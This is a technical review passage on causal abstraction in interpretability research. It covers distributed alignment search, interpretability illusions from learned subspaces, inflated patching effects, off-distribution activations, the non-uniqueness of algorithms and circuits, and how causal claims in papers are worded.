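| Inner variables of the algorithm | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
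| The range itself, as one variable | 0.72 |

Suppose the base prompt has a range of $2 to $6 and a price of $1.50, and the source prompt has a range of $3 to $9 and a price of $5. The correct answer to the base prompt is no. If Alpaca checks the lower limit, swapping in "above the lower limit" from the source should change the answer to yes, because $1.50 is also below $6. If it uses the midpoint, swapping in the source's midpoint of $6 should leave the answer at no, because $1.50 is $4.50 away and half the width of the base range is only $2. Swapping in the whole source range should also leave the answer at no.

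Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS to find the subspaces. It learns the number of dimensions as well as their orientation. Successful alignments needed only 5 to 10% of the dimensions for each variable. The two limit checks appeared most clearly around layer 10 of 32, at a position shortly after the price. At that position in layer 10, the IIA for both checks together was 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one. They think the model later copies the results to the last token.

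The first algorithm is a less detailed version of the second, so the two are compatible. The evidence against the other two is reasonably good, since random rotations already give them an IIA of about 0.60. But Wu and colleagues searched only from the first digit of the price onwards, so they would have missed any representation of the range or its midpoint that Alpaca might form earlier, while processing the instruction.

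The strongest evidence comes from testing alignments in settings they were not learned on. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for the lower-limit check with the range fixed at $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second, which is consistent with a variable that records the result of a comparison regardless of the prices. Alignments for both checks also still had an IIA of 0.83 when unrelated text preceded the instruction, and when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

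These transfer tests also helped identify false positives. When Wu and colleagues applied the method to the first layer of a randomly initialised model of the same size, some alignments reached 0.69, close to the 0.66 that comes from always giving the most common answer. They also found subspaces that made the random model favour "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". All these alignments fell to zero on the transfer tests.

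Alpaca's mistakes make its IIA harder to interpret. The algorithms describe perfect performance, so the model's errors usually lower the score even if the proposed mechanism is right. On 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA for both limit checks was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these examples and narrowly misses the correct output. Researchers could test this more directly with an algorithm that also described the errors.

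A poor result does not show that a network lacks an algorithm, since the search may miss the algorithm or its variables may not lie in linear subspaces. More flexible maps could find such variables, but a map that is flexible enough can fit almost any algorithm to the network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even an IIA of 100% would identify only one of possibly several correct descriptions.

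### Later uses of the same swaps

Researchers can use DAS to locate variables, the task on which it did best in the MIB benchmark. They can also use the swaps to change a network. In interchange intervention training, they hold the algorithm and the alignment fixed and adjust the network's weights until the swaps have the intended effects. For example, they would train the adding network on ordinary sums and also train it to output 14 when h1 comes from [4, 5, 6] and everything else comes from [1, 3, 5].

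*CAuSE* (2025), a method for producing written explanations of classifiers that combine different kinds of input, uses a similar training loss. The loss penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' output probabilities after matching interventions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses several algorithms together to describe a network more accurately, and measures the result by IIA. Several algorithms may suit a network better than one that has to explain everything it does.

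### Older methods as tests of smaller algorithms

*Causal Abstraction* also redescribes many existing methods as tests of very simple algorithms.

| Method | Algorithm it tests |
|---|---|
| LIME and other tests of behaviour | The input determines the output |
| Mediation analysis | The input affects a component, which affects the output |
| Ablation and circuit tests | The input and an on/off switch together determine the output |

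The usual form of activation patching is the interchange intervention. In mediation analysis, if the input affects the output only through the component, the algorithm needs no separate arrow from the input to the output.

For ablation, the switch records only whether the researcher has removed the component. The algorithm has no variable for the concept that the component supposedly represents. *Causal Abstraction* says that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept, not how. In the adding network, zeroing h1 changes the output from 9 to 5, which shows that h1 matters. But zeroing a unit that held 4 for some other reason would give the same result on this input.

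The framework also connects to integrated gradients. If we apply that method to all the neurons in a layer, with their activations on the source input as the baseline, the scores add up to the exact difference in output between the original run and a run with the whole layer swapped. This follows from completeness, which does not guarantee that each neuron's share is right. A single patched run gives the same total directly and is faster than computing the integral.

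Zhang thinks the theory so far mainly formalises existing methods, and much of it does restate them in new terms. But it also shows how little of an algorithm most experiments test. If a circuit preserves a model's answers after researchers ablate everything else, it may contain the right components, but the experiment doesn't test whether the labels given to those components are correct.

Steering, which usually adds a chosen vector to a model's activations, needs a different alignment because it may produce activations that no input would. If a direction has the same value on every input, like the difference between the two hidden units in the first section, swapping along it changes nothing, but adding a large vector in that direction might still change the model's answers. *Causal Abstraction* therefore allows researchers to define alignments directly in terms of steering, but says these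 may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how it reasons. The same distinction applies to the edits of random attention heads that made Alpaca more truthful.

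## Learned subspaces that produce the effect they report

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction that changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts, even if the network itself never uses that direction for this purpose, because training optimizes only for the right output. Finding such a direction therefore doesn't by itself show that the network stores the algorithm's variable along it.

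### A silent unit that a patch switches on

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 2·h2 + h3.

The signal passes through h3. The unit h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but has the same value on every input.

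Suppose we patch from x = 3 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of h1 and h2. The source activations are (3, 0, 3) and the base activations are (1, 0, 1), so their components along this direction are 3/√2 and 1/√2. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, 2/√2, and adds the result, (1, 1, 0), to the base activations.

| What we patch | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
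|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| h1 and h2 together | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching the mixed direction gives the same output as patching h3, although it leaves h3 unchanged. The two inputs differ in h1, and the patch spreads that difference over h1 and h2, which activates h2. If we instead patch all of h1 and h2, the output doesn't change, because h2 keeps its usual value of 0. The +2 that (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds to h2 cancels the −2 from (1, −1, 0)/√2.

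### Name positions in GPT-2

MLP layers have plenty of room for misleading directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the layer's neurons vary with the signal passing between those components, and some combination of the neurons can write to the direction the later component reads.

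Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object identification task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between these heads and the name movers. They used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

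| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same, without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction. The test sentences used new names, places and templates, so the direction had not simply fitted the training examples. When Makelov and colleagues computed the patch's contribution with random weights instead of the MLP's own, DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. The direction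 therefore seems to reflect the layer's position in the network more than what the layer learned.

The residual stream is their success case. The direction learned there had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. At the last position, everything earlier layers pass on goes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patched state. They recommend running searches like DAS at such bottlenecks.

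### Rank-one edits

The same mechanism may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that causal tracing does not identify. ROME adds a matrix of the form abᵀ to an MLP's output weights, so the edited MLP adds the vector a to the residual stream in proportion to its neurons' activity along b. An intervention on one direction is very similar, since its effect depends on the activity along that direction, and the output weights determine which vector it adds to the residual stream.

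Makelov and colleagues computed the closest such intervention to each of a set of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, the intervention and the edit had nearly the same effects. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. A rank-one edit can therefore insert a fact by opening a dormant path through an MLP layer, even if that layer doesn't store the fact.

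### Are these effects illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly object to the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. In the toy network, this shortens the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). A patch computed with the shortened vector keeps only 20% of the original effect, so the direction that carries the signal fails the test.

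The same calculation gives 40% for the misleading direction, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. If we rescale the shortened vectors to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires, both keep their full effect. Either way, the test cannot identify the genuine direction in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP writes in 768 dimensions instead of one.

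The labels in the toy network also depend on the choice of axes. After a suitable rotation, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the unit that carries x to the output, and the other two units are disconnected and dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that redescribing a transformer in a similar way would mean mixing an MLP's neurons with other components, which seem to have different functions.

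Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, and the logit difference can fall without changing any answer. But several heads carry the position signal in this circuit, so removing half of the logit difference through a single component is still a substantial effect. Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to another experiment. Makelov and colleagues learned directions that make GPT-2 XL answer one factual prompt with the answer to another, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than return the source prompt's answer. This objection does not affect the link to ROME, which starts from ROME's own edits.

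If researchers established such cases, Wu and colleagues would regard them as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The MLP direction is a cause in the interventionist sense, but the −8% for the whole layer suggests that it does not help to explain how GPT-2 normally tracks the names, unless two parts of the layer both carry the information and cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues find such cancellation less likely, partly because a direction like this also exists when the weights are random.

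### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses whole-state patching as a general baseline for the effects of learned directions. Whole-state patching replaces all the activations at a given place and involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. Yet patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the direction isolates a concept especially well.

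Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the state. To first order, a patch along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

(w·d)(d·Δ).

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects sum to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together have an effect of the opposite sign.

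In the toy network, w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (2, 0, 2), so whole-state patching changes the output by 2. The largest effect of any single direction is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|) = ½(2 + √40) ≈ 4.16,

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ. Patching along it gives an output of 5.16, although the source input itself gives only 3. The remaining directions contribute −2.16.

The largest effect a direction can have is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole state, where θ is the angle between w and Δ. There is no excess if the two vectors point the same way. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output. At that angle, the best direction has about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

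The usual cross-entropy loss favours directions with inflated effects because it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer. A squared error with a fixed target stops rewarding a larger effect once the effect reaches the target. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They patched the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations, and each model's median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect. With the same starting directions and a squared error that used the whole-state effect as its target, the median difference from that effect was 3%.

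They also mapped 18,221 places inside six smaller models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, cross-entropy DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they accounted for the contribution of one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. The median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

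One of the larger excesses occurred when Qwen2.5-0.5B processed a film review. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole state produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching only the DAS direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their original values, the direction's effect fell to about 9%. Patching the direction had made later heads attend more to the patched word, but patching the whole state had not. Across all the places they mapped, freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess.

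### A benchmark that rewards large effects

This affects how to read CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating linguistic features by how much their interventions change the output. Across the benchmark's models, the median score of DAS was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, which matters on 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected the swap, simpler methods such as the difference between class averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19, in all five models they re-ran.

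CausalGym also reports selectivity, a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By this measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models. DAS's lead in the main ranking is therefore poor evidence that it finds better locations.

Interchange intervention accuracy measures only whether the output is right, so it can fail to detect an effect larger than the network's own. A direction that succeeds on every pair scores 100%, even if it moves the logits three times as far as the network does.

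Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses this place.

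They also recommend freezing attention to see how much of the effect depends on it. All of this takes at most five patched runs per test pair.

The check measures the size of an effect, so it cannot show that a direction is the right one. In the toy network, swapping the misleading direction and swapping the whole state both change the output by 2, so the ratio is exactly 1. The check reveals the problem only if we compare the direction with h1 and h2 together, since swapping both in full doesn't change the output. A direction with a larger effect than the whole state also isn't necessarily misleading. In GPT-2, the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

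### Activations outside the normal range

A patch can also create a combination of activations that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. If we take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which lies outside the disc. They found similar departures from natural activations with three common methods: adding the difference between two class averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS.

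Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate "hidden pathways", which are inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a network assigns a state h to class A if the sum of three units is positive, and one of the units is

ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4).

This unit is 0 on all the natural states, which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit rises to 0.5 while the other two stay at 0, so the network outputs A. The intervention produces the expected output, but through a unit that never contributes to that output on natural states.

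A departure can also seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts. They also added a training penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones with the same values of the algorithm's variables. On the price-range task in Alpaca, a small penalty reduced the departures without lowering accuracy. But a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway, and they had no general way to identify which departures are harmful.

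Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to make such cases identifiable. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and disabling them showed which interventions depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal behaviour, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on this task relied mainly on the pathways. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7%.

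Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign. On the pronoun task, successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. A better test was to rerun the model with later neurons clamped to the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but was much less reliable when only their combination was unusual.

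In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is compatible with the widespread excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because the clamping covered only MLP neurons at the last position, while much of that excess ran through attention. The clamping also missed nearly all the planted pathways that kept each neuron within its range.

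### Controls for a learned intervention

A claim that a learned direction shows how a network normally works now needs several controls, since each can miss something.

| Control | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New names, sentences and templates | A direction that fits only the training pairs | An inflated effect that all inputs share |
| Whole-state patching at the same place | An effect that the network does not produce there | Real contributions that cancel |
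| The same search with random weights | A result that does not depend on what the layer learned | A misleading direction that depends on the trained weights |
| Frozen attention | An effect that works by redirecting attention | A dormant path through an MLP |
| Clamped later neurons | Reliance on neurons outside their normal ranges | Unusual combinations of normal values |

Researchers should also report the training objective and, where possible, repeat the search with the whole-state effect as the target. If the excess effect then disappears, it came from the original training objective.

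Claiming only that an intervention controls a model's output requires less evidence than claiming that it shows how the model computes that output. An intervention that uses a dormant path can support the weaker claim, provided that it works on new inputs and has no unwanted effects in other contexts.

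## When many algorithms fit the same network

A learned intervention can pass every control in the last section and still leave open whether the proposed algorithm is the only one that fits. To see how two algorithms can fit, take the adding network that starts with b + c and give it one more unit:

h1 = a, h2 = b + c, h3 = c, output = h1 + h2.

The unit h3 is a spare copy of c, which the output does not use. An algorithm that first computes b + c passes every swap if we match that sum with h2. A rival algorithm first computes S1 = a + b and then adds w = c. To test it, we describe the same activations by three new coordinates,

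u = h1 + h2 − h3, w = h3, v = h1.

On every input, u equals a + b and the output equals u + w. The base input [1, 3, 5] gives the activations (1, 8, 5), so u is 4. On the source input [4, 5, 6], u is 9. If we set u to 9, leave w and v unchanged, and convert back to the original units, we get (1, 13, 5). The network then outputs 14, as the rival algorithm predicts.

The rival passes every other swap too, although no unit holds a + b. Checking for unnatural activations would not rule it out, because the network also produces (1, 13, 5) on the input [1, 8, 5].

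*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) credits *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) with showing that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with several of the network's subspaces.

### Any algorithm, given a free choice of map

Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result. Suppose the alignment map may be any invertible function of a layer's activations, and interventions use only values from other runs, as interchange interventions do. Then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

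1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one. Texts and digital images are countable.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
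5. The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. Without h3, the adding network violates it, because [1, 3, 5] and [1, 4, 4] both give the activations (1, 8). No map could recover a + b from those activations, since it is 4 for the first input and 5 for the second. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the assumption if activations are exact real numbers. They also checked 1.28 million inputs in one small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

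The proof constructs the map one layer at a time:

1. A layer has only countably many states on ordinary inputs, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. We can therefore choose a map that gives each state its own value in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state, and with it the values of all the algorithm's variables up to that point.
2. A swap combines coordinates from different runs. We can read off the value each variable should now have, and so work out the algorithm's answer.
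3. If no ordinary run produces this combination, we are still free to choose which activations it stands for. We choose activations from which the rest of the network gives the algorithm's answer. There are uncountably many to choose from, so every combination can have its own.

The map is in effect a look-up table. In the third step, whoever builds it works out the algorithm's answer and picks activations to match, so the network need not contain anything like the algorithm's intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

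### High scores on untrained models

To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) with a reversible network, a small neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. They first tried it on hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both unmatched. One algorithm for this task starts by comparing the objects within each pair. With rotations, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) dropped substantially in the third layer. With reversible networks, its IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, and it also exceeded 80% when the network being analyzed had random weights.

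They then used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm's one inner variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a reversible network as the map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

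The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not solve the task. They can still score high because a swap mixes two runs, and the map can send the mixture to activations that happen to produce the right name. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the model still fails. The formal definition of abstraction includes the case with no intervention, so an untrained model does not implement the algorithm, whatever its IIA. Researchers should therefore at least report the model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA.

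That precaution is not enough for models that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues also trained small networks to follow one of two known algorithms for the same logical problem. One algorithm computes "(p and q) or (q and r)", and the other computes "q and (p or r)". When the map was a rotation, the algorithm that a network had been trained to follow scored almost 100% in the relevant layer, while the other scored about 75% or 65%, depending on which algorithm the network had been trained to follow. When the map was a more flexible reversible network, both algorithms scored close to 100%, so the scores could no longer be used to identify the correct one.

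### The case for linear maps

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS, the theorem no longer applies, but they have to assume that the network stores its variables in linear subspaces, which they might want to test. If they allow any map, they learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score.

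The experiments give some support to linear maps. On IOI, the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy during training, while the eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as evidence for linear encoding, but say they cannot formally justify the inference. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task. The setup of the experiment with known algorithms also favoured rotations, because training had placed each variable in its own set of neurons.

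Researchers disagree about how often networks use non-linear encodings. Small recurrent networks can store a sequence in layers, "like an onion", where a vector's size indicates a symbol's position. Other researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle in language models. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a non-linear representation, while Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, count it as linear but multidimensional. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

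Requiring the map to be linear does not make the answer unique, because the map that fitted the rival algorithm to the adding network was linear. No rotation would have worked, because swapping along the direction that reads a + b moves the output from 9 to only 12.33 instead of 14. But if the spare unit held 10c instead of c, the same kind of swap would give 13.98, which most tests would accept as 14. So whether the restriction to rotations excludes the rival can depend on the scale of a unit that has no effect on the output.

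### Limits on complexity

Researchers could prefer the simplest map that scores well instead of requiring linear maps. They had the same debate about probes, because a complex enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. Their proposals included comparing a probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how concisely the data can be described with the probe's help. Sutter and colleagues think this debate was never settled.

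The complexity of an alignment map is still worth reporting. In the 410-million-parameter model, one- and two-layer maps reached perfect alignment only later in training, so training made the algorithm easier to find. A curve of alignment against map complexity can show this change, which a single score from a powerful map would miss. But the curve can't settle how much complexity is too much. A network might use a variable that only a complicated map can extract, and a simple map can fit a rival algorithm, as in the adding network, where that map needs only one addition and one subtraction.

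### Tests on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether the IOI maps worked with new names. In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When they tested on different names, they found no successful alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the reversible network still aligned perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. Similarly, in the earlier work on Alpaca, alignments found in a random model failed when the prompts changed.

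Testing on new inputs is the most useful practical safeguard, but it depends on those inputs being different in a relevant way. The maps that fitted both algorithms for the logical problem had passed a test on new examples of the usual kind. In the adding network, no choice of numbers can separate the two algorithms, because both alignments are exact for all inputs.

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless make generalisation central to their answer to the theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists, however complicated the map is. On their interventionist view, if a researcher can use the map to produce every effect the algorithm predicts, it provides the control that a causal account requires. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation.

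Two circuits for hierarchical equality illustrate the difference. The first checks each pair and then compares the results. The second computes the final answer directly from all four objects and separately records whether the first pair matches, but never uses that record. The record and the answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so the second circuit also implements the first algorithm under a suitable map. But to carry out the corresponding interventions on the second circuit, a researcher has to replace the rule that computes the answer, not just overwrite a value.

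One response is to prohibit such interventions. A rule that allows overwriting only single units would exclude the rival algorithm in the adding network, because changing h3 never changes the output. But trained networks often spread variables over many neurons, so this rule would also exclude algorithms they seem to follow. Geiger and colleagues point out that a pure interventionist account gives no reason to prefer one set of permitted interventions to another, as long as each provides control.

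Another response is to require that the matched parts of the network represent the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation: a part must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose a network treats two different faces as the same and so gives the wrong answer. We can call this a misrepresentation only if we keep the simple algorithm and treat the case as an error. A more complicated algorithm that included the mistake would fit the network perfectly. The third condition already requires a preference for some algorithms over others, so it can't supply that preference.

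Geiger and colleagues base the preference on the explanation's purpose, which is to predict behavior on new inputs. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we expect the child to solve it with arrows pointing up or down too. If the child fails, the explanation was too general. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. A map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to give such predictions.

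This is a good reason to discount the look-up tables in the proof. But Geiger and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they write that even reversible networks could not learn the required maps. The networks did fail on an algorithm for hierarchical equality that stores the identity of the first object, where IIA stayed around 50%, but they learned the maps for most of the other algorithms easily enough to score well on ordinary test data. Their account also gives no reason to prefer either of the adding network's two algorithms, since both make equally good predictions about every new input. To choose between them, on their view, we would have to consider further aims, such as predicting how the network will change with more training.

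### Circuits that depend on the sample

Circuits, which specify the components involved but not the algorithm, are not unique either, partly because a component's effect can differ from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a connection's score, the effect of patching it, as a random variable that depends on the prompt and on the altered prompt that supplies the patch. A researcher can compute the score exactly for a fixed pair of prompts, but most circuit searches average it over a sample of prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages.

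The sample of prompts can change which connections a researcher includes in a circuit. Suppose patching connection A always lowers the logit difference by 0.5, while patching connection B lowers it by 5 on one prompt in ten and has no effect on the rest. Both have an average effect of 0.5. If a researcher tests 20 random prompts and keeps every connection with an average effect of at least 0.4, A is always included, but B is included only if patching it has an effect on at least two of the 20 prompts, which happens about 61% of the time.

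Méloux and colleagues measured exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 Small on IOI and found that they varied widely between prompts of the same kind. Gradient estimates such as edge attribution patching added further variation. They also searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement and naming a later year. They reran each search on 100 datasets sampled with replacement from the original. They also paraphrased prompts, changed the strength of the noise used to corrupt them, and switched between means and medians.

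The researchers compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the total number of distinct connections across the two. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 would score 60/140, or 0.43. Almost every kind of change produced substantially different circuits. When the researchers varied several settings at once on the later-year task in GPT-2 Small, no method was consistently more stable than the others.

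Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's causal effect is not a fixed property. This is right if the effect is supposed to hold for a whole task, but the variation between exact scores is real rather than measurement error. Connection B matters on some prompts and not on others, and finding out which would help researchers understand the model better. More data would make B's average effect more precise, but the effect would still vary between prompts. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable their circuits are. Reporting the spread of scores between prompts would also show whether one circuit reasonably describes the task at all.

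### What a causal claim should state

These results have led some researchers to ask for more precise claims. Joshi and colleagues want each study to state its estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the study's question, such as the change in the refusal rate when someone overwrites a layer's activations. The intervention class is the set of changes the claim covers. The equivalence class contains all the hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look and weigh the same, so they belong to one equivalence class unless a magnet is available to test them.

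In the adding network, the estimand could be the output after the first sum is swapped. The equivalence class contains both algorithms if the intervention class includes all invertible linear maps, but only the one that computes a + b first if the interventions are limited to rotations. Reporting only that "the network computes a + b first" would hide this dependence on the intervention class.

The equivalence class need not always be small. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require knowing only which subspace contains a concept, while editing one piece of knowledge requires identifying its individual coordinates. Sparse autoencoders may not identify these coordinates uniquely. Their reconstructions stay the same if the features are mixed and the decoder is adjusted to undo the mixing. The penalty for active features rules out many such mixtures, but not necessarily all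 of them. One solution might therefore have separate features for "speech" and "music" while an equally good one combines them.

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers to see how researchers word their findings. They placed each claim's method and wording on Pearl's causal ladder. A probe, for example, supports first-rung claims, but they put the wording "the model encodes X" on the third rung. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, by one rung in 76 claims and by two in 23. These gaps were about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, and most common in papers on finding circuits.

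The figure of about half depends heavily on how one reads ordinary words. Joshi and colleagues say that "encodes" often means "can be decoded from", and that "the circuit" may just be a name for the circuit someone found. When they excluded the 12 gaps that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original rating with some human checks. In an automated repeat with a fixed prompt, the same model found gaps in only 41.9% of claims. Seven models agreed only moderately on how strongly the claims were worded, and their agreement was below the level that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

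Joshi and colleagues also rate "necessary for the behaviour" as a stronger claim than an ablation can establish. That is too strict for a claim about particular prompts, because a researcher can rerun those prompts with the component ablated. The rating makes more sense if "necessary" means that no replacement value and no other route could preserve the behaviour. They say their study measures how readers might misunderstand claims, not whether the findings are true.

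In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) selected ten papers from four areas of the field and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its evidence would single out the claimed cause. Instead, the papers often presented a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as causal support. Two human coders audited a sample of 30 and found the same general pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

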